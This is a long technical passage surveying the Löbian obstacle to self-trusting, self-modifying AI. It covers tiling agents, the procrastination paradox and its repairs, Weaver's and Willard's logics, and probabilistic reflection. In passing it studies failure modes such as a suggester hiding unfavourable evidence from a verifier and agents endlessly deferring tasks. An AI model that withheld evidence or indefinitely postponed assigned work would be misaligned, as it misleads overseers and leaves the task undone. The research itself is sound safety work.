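Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for ways around the obstacle without using K. One idea is to accept an act if it is safe *or* if T proves that it meets this same condition. The condition then follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem every act meets it, however harmful. Payor's definition of a good program also refers to its own provability, but it has "and" where this one has "or", so a program that refuses chocolate can't be good, whatever T proves.

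An agent could instead accept an act if T proves it safe, or proves that T proves it safe, and so on for any number of layers. When a successor acts, the parent knows only that T proves that some number of layers is enough. To get an actual number, the parent would have to trust T's proof that one exists, and it has no such trust.

A more successful idea uses an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which contains T and has axioms stating that the next theory is sound. An agent that reasons in T₀ can build one that reasons in T₁, and every agent in the chain uses a theory at least as strong as T.

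In its simplest form, this sequence is inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. So T₀ proves that if 0 = 1 is provable in T₀, it is also provable in T₁. But T₀ also asserts that whatever T₁ proves is true. T₀ therefore proves "if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it follows that T₀ proves 0 = 1.

The paper prevents this by attaching a condition to each level. Let Z be a much stronger system than T. If T is PA, then Z can be the set theory ZF. The axioms of the theory Tₙ now assert:

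**If n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in Z, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.**

For any particular n, T can check the condition by calculation, so each theory still trusts the next one. But T₀ can raise all the indices in a proof only if the conditions hold at every level, which amounts to Z being consistent. T₀ can't prove that, so it loses reflection for its own proofs.

To show that T₀ is consistent, suppose that it proves a contradiction. The axioms of T are true, so one of the new axioms must be false. That means the axiom's condition holds and T₁ proves something false. T₁ must then have a false new axiom too, and so on down the sequence. Every condition therefore holds, and Z is consistent.

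A system slightly stronger than T can carry out this argument. If T₀ proved a contradiction, that system could check the proof and so prove Z consistent, which it is too weak to do. So T₀ is consistent.

The drawback is that T₀ also proves that the conditions can't all hold, because if they did, T₀ could trust itself. T₀ therefore proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which is false if ZF is consistent, as almost every mathematician assumes. An agent that reasons in T₀ could prove that a search for a contradiction in ZF will eventually succeed, and might build a successor whose work depends on the result.

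Fallenstein's later sequence of sound theories avoids such false theorems, but each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. That is enough for a goal such as never performing a forbidden act, but not for a goal that the agent must eventually reach.

### Unknown surroundings and probabilities

The paper also extends the model to worlds whose fixed rules the agent knows only in part. The parent can't predict S's sensor readings, so it needs a proof that covers every reading S might receive. The Vingean principle allows this because it requires the parent to reason in general terms about S's sensor readings as well as its acts.

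*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes the further extension to probability and expected utility as "very crude". The paper leaves open what criterion an agent that reasons with probabilities should use when it modifies itself.

The difficulty arises partly because new information can lower a probability but never invalidates a proof. Suppose S concludes from its own tests that a new chemical is 99 per cent certain to be harmless. The parent can't simply adopt this conclusion, because it may have evidence that S lacked.

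Probability also makes it harder to separate the suggester from the verifier. If T is sound, a bad suggester can't get the verifier to accept a false theorem. But suppose the agent has tested the chemical on ten fish and seven have died. A suggester that presents only the three survivors can make the chemical look safe. The verifier can't detect this unless it does its own search for the missing evidence.

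Limited computing power is another problem, because an agent that always picks the best act would have to compare more possibilities than any real computer can. A satisficer, which accepts any act that meets a fixed standard, can settle for a poor successor when a better one is available. The Gödel machine's rule, which is to replace code only when the new version does better, does not fully specify how to compare the two versions.

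One reader thought that the paper gave too much weight to the impossibility of perfect maximization. Poker players can't see all the cards, so they maximize their expected winnings. A computer that can't work out every consequence could likewise maximize expected utility, given the calculations it has had time to make. It would need to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't proved or disproved, as Dai had suggested doing in the discussion of quining.

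### Would ordinary program verification be enough?

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. If each self-modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million modifications have a 63 per cent chance of causing one. A proof from true axioms adds no new risk at each step. He expected early self-modifications to happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for such proofs.

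Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, accepted that proofs could be useful but doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered. Steinhardt considered a program that would replace the procedure it uses to choose actions. No method can decide for every possible replacement whether it is an improvement, but the program can propose replacements that are easy to analyse.

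For example, the analysis could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions. If any state in region 1 can lead to any state in region 2, the analysis treats all of region 1 as leading to region 2. This may raise false alarms, but it never misses a real danger, and a computer can check every route through the regions. Engineers use such methods on fairly complex systems. Steinhardt added that one could simply require every proposed modification to come with a proof that it is safe.

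Fallenstein replied that work on the Löbian obstacle starts from this requirement. It is program B's rule in the chocolate model. People object to the rule because it rejects the kind of successor we want, not merely because it rejects some safe programs.

Steinhardt would trust the first program because it accepts a change only with a proof of safety, so its changes will be safe. This reasoning is good, but the program can't apply it to a successor that works the same way. Fallenstein imagined a chain of a million AI systems, each designing the next. The builders of the first system can't analyse the code of the last, so they have to argue that each system accepts only safe successors. The first system needs the same argument when it builds the second.

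Verification with a fixed checker can avoid this problem. Each agent acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors that keep both of these restrictions. An agent can prove in T that a successor's code contains the restrictions without proving that T is sound. People who accept that T is sound can then conclude that the whole chain is safe. This approach is close to Dai's subset rule, and it removes much of the reason for the tiling work if the designer is content to keep T permanently.

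It doesn't satisfy the action criterion, though, because the parent can prove that S keeps the restrictions but not that building S will turn out OK. The designer therefore has to add a separate rule for building successors, and the agent has to recognise when an act falls under it. Such acts might include writing a program as data and running it, or persuading somebody else to build a machine. Making the agent's own code unchangeable doesn't help, because a computer with fixed circuits can still run any program.

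Another participant in the exchange described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box, which also contains a puppy and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The participant asked whether, if the robot could rewrite its own code with the module's approval, the module would really reject replacing a slow sorting procedure with a faster one.

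The robot can switch to a new procedure that gives the same results without meeting the obstacle, because ordinary verification can show that the results are the same. The obstacle appears when the robot proposes a better safety module that would approve plans the old module couldn't assess. How much the tiling work matters in practice therefore depends on how much of the improvement has to come from changes to the checker and its logic.

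Steinhardt and Fallenstein also disagreed about what human reasoning shows about AI. People reason fairly reliably about their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. Steinhardt took this as a sign that a safe AI could reason similarly.

Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine being a computer simulation of a human brain that tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that with ordinary careful reasoning, the simulation would either end up with different values or lack the confidence to make most of the changes. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that might give enough confidence, though Fallenstein allowed that some other kind of reasoning might work.

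A more general objection was that the model might have little to do with real AI. One reader compared it to modelling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights after each game. Yudkowsky conceded that work on the Löbian obstacle might not bring anyone closer to a safe AI. But he thought stable self-modification was probably like chess, where someone who couldn't describe a perfect player even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a practical one. A precise model also lets people say exactly where it fails, and this one fails for probabilities.

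### Demski's work on trust between agents

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties when they modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

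Updateless agents are a good place to start. Such an agent chooses its policy in advance, and if that policy is the best one by its own standards, the agent has no reason to build a successor that departs from it. An agent that revises its judgements as evidence comes in has a harder problem, because its successor may learn something and then act in a way the parent would have rejected.

Demski asks more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. Self-modification is one case, because the agent has to trust a later version of itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's outline of the programme, applies the question to AI systems deciding whether to preserve their own safety properties and to people deciding whether to trust an AI. It also covers the reverse case, whether an AI will interfere with human decisions.

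At MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Abram Demski supervises research on agents that do revise their judgements (*Abram Demski*). The model uses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them and improve these probabilities over time. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. The problem is to find out when the first should trust the second.

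If the work goes well, MATS expects it to produce advice for engineers, including those who build language models. Demski is also trying to guess what that advice will be so he can suggest machine-learning research that could start sooner.

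## A program that postpones its task by trusting its successor

The Löbian obstacle makes a program reject good successors. A program that trusts its successors too easily can instead postpone its task forever, because each program hands the task to the next and none of them does it. The fifth demand on a replacement protocol, that the task gets done, is meant to prevent this failure.

In the standard example, a program can at each step press a button or hand over to an exact copy of itself, which has the same choice at the next step. The goal is for one of these programs to press the button, no matter when. Yudkowsky described the problem in a note called "The Procrastination Paradox". In *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, lists the note among the results of a December 2013 workshop held there.

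### The argument line by line

The program hands over if T proves that a later program will press the button, and otherwise presses it. Let E(n) be the sentence "some program presses the button at step n or later". The program at step n then searches for a proof of E(n + 1). Suppose T has the reflection principle for its own proofs. T then proves each of these lines for every n:

1. The program at step n + 1 presses the button, or T proves E(n + 2). This follows from the program's code.
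2. If the program at step n + 1 presses the button, then E(n + 1).
3. If T proves E(n + 2), then E(n + 2). This is the reflection principle.
4. If E(n + 2), then E(n + 1), because a press at step n + 2 or later is also a press at step n + 1 or later.
5. Therefore E(n + 1).

Line 5 is the theorem that the program at step n searches for, so that program hands control to its successor. The same happens at every step, so no program ever presses the button.

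No single handover looks like a mistake, because the program has a valid proof in T that a press is still to come. After a million steps without a press, it has the same proof about the steps ahead. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the argument to a recursion with no base case. Each step passes the job to a later one, but nothing shows that the passing ever stops.

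The argument depends on line 3. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves E(n + 2), then E(n + 2)" only if it already proves E(n + 2), so adding line 3 as an axiom also adds the unwanted conclusion. The other lines only make that conclusion look reasonable. Even if we disconnected the button from every program, adding the reflection principle would still let T prove, by Löb's theorem, that somebody presses it. The logic in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* avoids line 3 by letting a system prove that its theorems are "assertible" without inferring that they are true.

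### Postponement without a contradiction

The paradox also affects consistent systems, so the inconsistency of a system with full reflection for its own proofs cannot fully explain it. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each theory trusts the next one and none trusts itself. Let the program at step n reason in Tₙ. In line 1, the program at step n + 1 now presses the button or has a proof of E(n + 2) in Tₙ₊₁. Line 3 becomes "if Tₙ₊₁ proves E(n + 2), then E(n + 2)", which is a theorem of Tₙ. The other lines stay the same, and again every program hands over to its successor.

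These theories are consistent, but each one proves the false statements that the button will be pressed and that the set theory ZF contains a contradiction. A cleverer construction would not avoid such errors. In any sequence of theories that a computer can generate, if each theory trusts everything the next one proves, we can build the same chain of programs and get the same false theorem about the button.

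Łełyk and Walsh (2025) give a related general result in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. If a computer can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong theories, the theories can't all be 2-consistent and each prove that the next is 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency. For example, a 2-consistent theory can't falsely prove that some event will eventually happen.

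Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help either. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that may consult the oracle, and its answers must match what those programs do. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a chain of agents, each of which must press the button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below one. The only consistent answer is that a later press has probability one. No agent then has to press the button, and it is consistent for none of them to press it.

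### Agents inside their environment

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of its environment. Many other formal models of AI place the agent outside the world, where it receives observations and sends back actions but doesn't have to reason about its future versions. In Orseau and Ring's model, each action includes what the agent's code will be afterwards, so keeping the code unchanged is also a choice that needs a justification.

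The agent makes an observation o and chooses an act a. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, which gives a default act for every observation. A suggester may propose another act together with a proof in T of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback act)

where EU is expected utility. The agent performs the proposed act if the proof is valid, and otherwise performs the fallback act. Unlike the action criterion for tiling agents, which asks whether an act turns out OK, this rule compares the act with a default.

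To approve a successor of the same kind, the parent needs four facts. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, sets them out as separate conditions, each of which T must prove:

- The successor performs its fallback act, or an act that its theory T′ proves at least as good.
- The successor's fallback policy is worth at least as much as the parent's.
- Whatever T′ proves is true.
- The parent's act really installs the successor.

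The last condition can be relaxed to allow for faults. Suppose an installation fails one time in a hundred and is then worth nothing, the new fallback policy is worth 0.9, and the old one 0.85. The parent can still approve the successor, because its expected value is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is more than 0.85. Soares shows that in Botworld, a simulated grid of squares where robots can build other robots, an agent can prove the conditions about the environment. The condition on T′ concerns logic, so choosing a suitable environment cannot make it hold.

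In the button problem, the fallback act is to press the button, which is worth 1. Handing over is worth whatever the copy's choice is worth. If T and T′ are the same theory and it trusts itself, the agent proves that handing over is worth at least 1, so it hands over and the button stays unpressed.

If both theories are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the condition on T′ fails and the agent presses the button at step 1. All steps in this version are identical, so an agent that handed the task to a successor once would do so forever, and ZFC would have proved a falsehood. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. The same obstacle also makes the agent reject harmless improvements to its own code.

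Unlike the self-trusting agent, which waits because it has a proof, a Gödel machine can fail to press the button because it lacks one. Its default is to carry on unchanged, and it acts only on a proof that acting is *strictly* better. Pressing now is worth 1, but so is waiting if a later version presses. To press now, the machine would therefore have to prove that no later version will. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, and a machine with inconsistent axioms could find a proof for any act, including the best one. So a Gödel machine with no time limit waits at every step.

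### Deadlines, counters and weaker systems

Most people would repair the button problem by setting a deadline. Suppose a press counts only if it happens by step 8, and the programs reason using the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence. The program at step 8 could hand over to a successor only if it had a proof that a later program will press the button after step 8 but no later than step 8. Its theory is consistent and refutes that claim, so the program finds no proof and presses the button.

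The program at step 7 can work out that the program at step 8 will press the button, because its theory trusts the next one, so it hands over. The programs at steps 1 to 6 hand over for similar reasons, so the press comes at the last permitted moment, after seven handovers. A deadline doesn't help if a theory fully trusts itself, because such a theory is inconsistent and also proves that a press will come both after the deadline and before it. The deadline must also be fixed, because the original problem returns if each program may postpone it by one step.

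A counter can guarantee the press without a clock. Suppose the first program holds the number 7, every handover must lower the number by at least one, and a program that holds 0 must press the button. The press then comes at step 8 at the latest, however long each step takes. T can prove this by ordinary induction, since a program with 0 presses the button, and if every program with a smaller number leads to a press, so does a program with the next number. Each program only has to check that its successor's code obeys the rule, and doesn't have to trust its successor's proofs.

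The quantity must be one that can't fall for ever. If each handover halved it, the values would run 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on without reaching 0. The same commenter under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives the general condition that the relation between agents and their successors must be well-founded, meaning that it allows no endless chain. A finite universe would guarantee this, or the first agent could build such a relation into the chain. The designer needn't fix the chain's length in advance, because the first program could be allowed to choose any whole number for its successor. In PA_K, a number also falls at each handover, but only inside the proofs.

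Trusting only strictly weaker systems limits the number of handovers, as a counter does. Fallenstein and Soares build a tower of theories like PA(0), PA(1), PA(2), but with ZFC at the bottom as T₀. A chain that starts in T₇ reaches T₀ after seven handovers, and the agent there has no weaker theory to trust, so it presses at step 8. For a single task like this one, a plain number gives the same result without making each successor able to prove less than its parent.

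Discounting changes the goal itself. Suppose a press is worth 1 at step 1, 0.9 at step 2, 0.81 at step 3, and so on. Handing over is then worth at most 0.9, so the program presses immediately. Discounting also works for the Gödel machine, which can prove that pressing now is strictly better than waiting.

| Repair | When the press comes | What the program gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline at step 8 | step 8 | any value in a later press |
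| Counter that starts at 7 | step 8 at the latest | a chain of unlimited length |
| Theories from T₇ down to T₀ | step 8 | proof strength at every handover |
| Discount of 10 per cent a step | step 1 | indifference to timing |

In Fallenstein and Soares's construction, discounting also sets a deadline for every claim like "this chain of programs will earn at least 0.5", which no finite wait could otherwise refute. A press at step 7 is worth about 0.53 and a press at step 8 only about 0.48, so if nobody has pressed by the end of step 7, the claim is false.

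If the rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1 and their weights have a finite sum, the comparison between an act and the fallback becomes a Π₁ sentence. Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories can handle this form, so the agent can keep approving successors indefinitely. Without the limit on rewards, the program could have a reason to wait for ever. If every delay doubled the reward, for example, waiting would be 1.8 times as valuable at each step, even with a 10 per cent discount.

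Whether an AI should discount its goals is a separate question. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thought it might be possible to prove good behaviour for goals that very late actions barely affect, but asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Another found the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely. The same participant had offered a reason to care about it anyway, which they credited to Soares. On this view, a person sees at once that the button needs pressing now, even in the infinite case, so a model that leaves this out hasn't captured the person's reasoning. The objection that infinite situations are unlikely is also weaker than it looks, because the argument about deadlines lets a program that knows its world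 ends after a billion steps postpone the press until the last one.

### Why a prohibition is different

If the goal is reversed, no program may ever press the button. Let N(n) be the statement "no program presses the button at step n or later". Each program refrains from pressing, and hands over to a successor only if its theory proves that no later program will press. Otherwise it halts without a successor.

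With the same sequence of theories, Tₙ can prove that the next program doesn't press *and* that it hands over only with a proof of N(n + 2). Since Tₙ trusts that proof, it proves N(n + 1), and the program at step n hands over. Every program still relies on its successor, but this time the goal is met because each program also doesn't press. In the original problem, the next program presses *or* proves that a later one will, and every program can choose the second option.

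The two claims also differ in how they can be refuted. "Nobody ever presses" is a Π₁ sentence because a single press would refute it, so a parent needs to assume only that its successor is consistent to trust this conclusion. No single step can refute "somebody eventually presses", so a consistent theory can go on proving it forever even if nobody ever does.

For this reason, even Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's unsound theories are reliable about prohibitions. Fallenstein gets the same reliability from the later sequence of sound theories, and gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a suitable goal. The world has to be computable, so that a finite calculation can settle whether it still exists at a given time. Each theory in that sequence proves slightly more than the next, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.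 An agent that starts with a theory from that point on can have any number of successors of similar mathematical power.

A program can easily satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing, so a useful program also needs tasks. The program that treats a reservoir could use Fallenstein's theories for the prohibition "never release untreated water", which has to hold for as long as the chain lasts. A task such as "repair the pump" needs its own deadline or counter, and each new repair can start a new one.

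## Logics designed so that a program can trust itself

Program B in the chocolate model accepts a successor when T proves the successor safe. Most repairs so far changed that rule. A designer could instead keep the rule and look for a different T that proves "if T proves Y safe, then Y is safe" for every program Y. B would then accept its own copy.

Löb's theorem prevents every consistent system that meets its premises from proving its own reflection principle. The proof uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3 and a sentence that refers to its own provability. A logic for self-trust must therefore lack one of these or prove only something weaker than the reflection principle.

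### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* starts with a simple case of trust. A machine is allowed to perform some act once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that works in the same system T and reports when it has found a proof of A. When the report arrives, the machine can establish that T proves A, but it can't infer A from that, so it still can't act. It has to get the proof and check every line, although the check is certain to succeed.

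The obvious remedy is to let the machine act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. Weaver gives two cases that this doesn't cover:

- The machine may prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. A ought to hold in both cases, but neither permission applies.
- The machine may prove "for every n, T proves A(n)" without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n codes no such proof, T can confirm this by calculation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. So T proves that every A(n) has a proof, but it can't prove the general statement, which expresses its own consistency.

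Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", to the language. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The most important axiom, called capture, is "if P, then P is assertible". The system lacks the converse, called release, so it can't infer P from "P is assertible". Adopting release would mean endorsing every justification, including those that rely on release, which Weaver considers circular.

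Let U be the system that adds this predicate and its axioms to T, plus one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. U proves that everything U proves is assertible. The axioms are assertible and the inference rule preserves assertibility, so every line of a proof is assertible. The same argument can't be made in PA about truth, because PA has no formula that expresses truth.

Omitting the release axiom prevents the liar paradox from making U inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So U proves that L is false. With release, if L were assertible, it would be true, which U has already refuted. U could therefore prove that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and would have proved both L and its negation. U also has to do without the assumption that every sentence either is or isn't assertible,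 because with it U could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Löb's theorem still applies to U, because capture gives D1 and D3 for the new predicate and another axiom gives D2. So if U proved "if P is assertible, then P", it would also prove P. Weaver replaces the reflection principle with a version that ends in "P is assertible" instead of P.

That version doesn't help program B as it stands, because B needs to conclude that Y is safe, so the acceptance rule has to change after all. Weaver's "box rule" allows a machine to act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A, which deals with both of the cases above. If T is sound, U never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for any number of layers. It isn't enough for T to be consistent. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" is consistent, but if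 T is that theory, U proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything else is then assertible too, so the box rule permits any act.

### A machine that activates its successor

The box rule lets a machine use a theorem that an assistant has found. A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, and Weaver handles this case by counting layers of assertibility.

The first machine may act if U proves that the act makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over (two layers would be "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved"). The second machine needs κ₂ layers, the third κ₃, and so on. The only axioms about these numbers are κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on.

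The first machine can now justify activating the second. The second machine acts only if U proves that its act gives the goal κ₂ layers. Whatever U proves is assertible, which adds one layer and brings the total to κ₁, the number the first machine needs.

All the machines use the same system, so none has a weaker logic than its parent. The trick resembles Fallenstein's constant K, which could be any whole number, but no whole numbers satisfy all of Weaver's equations because they would have to decrease forever. Weaver describes the system as nonstandard and assumes without proof that the earlier results about U carry over to it.

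The scheme also permits endless postponement, as in the button problem. The first machine must prove that the second will take some action, but activating a third machine counts as an action.

### Arithmetic without a guarantee of larger numbers

By Kleene's recursion theorem, one can add to any system the axiom "no proof of 0 = 1 exists in this system with this axiom included", but the enlarged system is usually inconsistent. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001), Willard calls a system self-justifying if it is consistent and proves its own consistency.

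Such a system can't satisfy all three derivability conditions. D2 and D3 both involve constructing a longer proof from given ones, and a longer proof normally has a larger Gödel number. PA can always prove that this larger number exists, because it proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product, but Willard's systems can't always do so.

These systems replace addition and multiplication with subtraction, division and a few other functions whose result is never larger than the largest input. Instead of x + y = z, they use z − x = y. This describes how the three numbers are related if z exists, but it doesn't imply that z exists. The systems have a name for each particular number, but no general law that every number has a larger one.

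| System | What it assumes always exists | Which of its own proofs it can show to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| ISREF | not even n + 1 | ordinary proofs |
| IS | sums, but not products | proofs that use no intermediate lemmas |

Both systems can still prove every Π₁ theorem of PA, restated in terms of subtraction and division. These include theorems such as "no step of this program is forbidden", as long as a finite calculation can check each step.

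Willard's proof that ISREF is consistent shows what omitting the law achieves. ISREF's axioms of self-trust amount to the claim that if a proof of A mentions no number above i, and i is not the last number, then A is true in the world that contains only the numbers from 0 to i.

Suppose one of these axioms is false. Then for some i, there is a proof that mentions no number above i but whose conclusion is false in the world from 0 to i. Take the smallest such i. ISREF's ordinary axioms are true in that world, because subtracting or dividing its numbers never gives a number outside it. So the proof must use an axiom of self-trust that is false there. But within that world, these axioms concern only smaller worlds, so there is a counterexample smaller than i. This contradicts the choice of i, so no axiom of self-trust is false.

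The argument assumes that the Π₁ theorems taken from PA are true. It would not work for PA itself, because adding one to the last number in a small world gives a number outside that world.

Little of the missing arithmetic can be restored. Pudlák proved that no consistent system containing Robinson arithmetic can prove the consistency of its own ordinary proofs. According to Willard, Robert Solovay extended this to systems that assume only that every number n has a successor, n + 1, provided they prove PA's Π₁ theorems about subtraction and division. Adding the successor axiom alone would therefore make ISREF inconsistent.

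### Is consistency enough?

The statement that a program is safe in Fallenstein's game is a Π₁ sentence, and every Π₁ sentence proved by a consistent system containing Robinson arithmetic is true. If such a system could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that every program it proves safe is safe, and a program using it could accept its own copy.

This reasoning fails in Willard's systems. It depends on the argument about step 57, which turns the record of a forbidden act into a proof that the program is unsafe. To make this argument for every possible step, the system has to prove that such a proof exists however long the record is, and ISREF does not prove this.

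Willard shows that a version of Löb's theorem holds even for systems that don't assume n + 1 always exists. If such a system is consistent and proves PA's Π₁ theorems about subtraction and division, it can't prove the reflection principle for every Π₁ sentence. ISREF does prove the principle for sentences of the form "some number passes this check". So a program using ISREF can trust its own proofs that something will happen, but not its proofs that something will never happen, which a prohibition needs.

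For prohibitions, ISREF has a weaker substitute, which Willard calls the tangibility reflection principle. If ISREF proves that no step of a program is forbidden, then no step up to x is forbidden, for any x with at least two numbers above it. Every number has at least two numbers above it, but ISREF can't prove this.

Lowering B's standard to match, so that B requires safety only at steps with two numbers above them, does not solve the problem. B's copy would apply the same standard to its own successors. When B uses the principle to judge the programs its copy accepts, it loses two more numbers and can conclude only that those programs are safe at steps with four numbers above them. The standard weakens at each handover, much as the level fell in the tower.

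ISREF is also awkward for ordinary reasoning about programs. It can't prove that every number has a double, so it can't prove that a program that doubles its input always has an answer to return. This makes ISREF a poor choice for a parent building a successor with more memory than its own.

Willard instead wanted to explain how people find the confidence to prove theorems at all when no conventional system can prove its own consistency. He suggested that people can assume that whatever they prove holds for all numbers of reasonable size.

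### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists often model rational agents with modal logics, which add operators such as "the agent knows that P" or "the agent believes that P" to ordinary logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines which of these logics are subject to Löb's theorem.

If we read □P as "the agent believes P", the derivability conditions become claims about the agent. By D1, it believes every theorem of the logic. By D2, it believes what follows from its beliefs. By D3, called positive introspection, if it believes P, it believes that it believes P. Löb's theorem follows if the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P". Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents must allow such sentences, because people understand them. Game theorists also use a self-referential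 sentence to define common knowledge, "P, and everybody knows this sentence".

| Logic | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | what the agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it | the agent knows every sentence |
| S5 | what the agent knows is true, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't | the agent knows every sentence |
| KD45 | the agent's beliefs are consistent, and it knows its own mind about what it believes and doesn't | the agent believes a contradiction |

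Positive introspection is not an axiom of S5, but it follows from the axioms. A fourth logic, by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, combines knowledge with belief and fails in both respects.

KD45 runs into another form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The logic includes the statement that the agent doesn't believe 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem this implies that the agent does believe 0 = 1.

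Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop positive introspection and don't imply Löb's theorem. What the agent knows is still true and its beliefs are still consistent, but it may know something without knowing that it knows it. One logic replaces introspection with a milder axiom: if the agent believes P, it doesn't believe that it fails to know P. The other weakens this further, requiring only that if the agent believes P, it doesn't *know* that it fails to know P.

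However, both are still subject to a shorter paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, because knowledge is true.
2. If D is true, the agent does not know D.
3. So the agent does not know D.
4. This is what D states, so D is a theorem.
5. By D1, the agent knows D, which contradicts line 3.

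The argument uses only a sentence that refers to itself, D1 and the principle that whatever is known is true, all of which Ahrenbach wants to keep. It doesn't use introspection. The models that Ahrenbach gives for the new logics contain no self-referential sentences, and S5 is also consistent without such sentences. The paradox doesn't arise for the belief operator alone, because beliefs needn't be true.

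Even for belief, a designer can't simply drop D3 (positive introspection) from a program that reasons by proof. If the program "believes" exactly the sentences that PA proves, D3 is a theorem of arithmetic, whether or not anyone lists it as an axiom. To avoid it, the designer would have to weaken the arithmetic, as Willard does, or base the program's beliefs on something other than proof.

### Probabilities that a system assigns to its own sentences

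Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no language able to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. The reason is the liar paradox, as with Weaver's predicate. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that such a language can still contain a probability function for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a way around the difficulty, with the drawback that some sentences get probabilities between 0 and 1.

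Let P(A) be the probability of a sentence A. P has to be consistent with logic, so it gives theorems of T probability 1 and contradictions probability 0. It should also describe its own values correctly. One might require that P(A) lies between a and b exactly when P gives probability 1 to the claim that it does.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why this is too much to ask. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then P is certain of this, which means that P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so it is less than 1. Both cases are contradictory. The 2013 result keeps one direction of the requirement:

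**If a < P(A) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(A) < b".**

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains how this approach handles a sentence such as "you give this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". The function P gives the sentence a probability of exactly 30 per cent. It also gives probability 1 to that figure lying between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but only a 30 per cent probability to its being below 0.3. The paradox would arise only if P assigned certainty to the exact figure, which it doesn't.

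This weakens D3. If P(A) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the claims that P(A) is greater than 0.999, greater than 0.9999 and so on, but not necessarily to the claim that P(A) is exactly 1. *How to express self-referential probability* instead rewords such principles, and argues that they should be stated using a truth predicate.

The 2013 result is still far from a replacement protocol. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not how to compute one. P also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that P obeys the principle in bold, because that would bring the contradiction back. A parent that reasons with P therefore can't be certain that its copy obeys the principle, which was supposed to make the copy trustworthy.

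A reader of the announcement found that the principle doesn't ensure good decisions either. Suppose an agent can choose between two boxes. The first pays 10 points if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true, and the second always pays 5. Let G be "P(G) is less than 0.1", so P(G) is 0.1. The first box then seems to be worth 9 points.

But if P is certain that the agent will take the second box, the principle places almost no limits on the probabilities P assigns for the case where the agent takes the first. P may give G a probability above one half in that case, which makes the first box worth less than 5. The agent then takes the second box, which makes P's prediction correct. Another reader who had tried to apply the principle to updateless decision theory reported similar problems.

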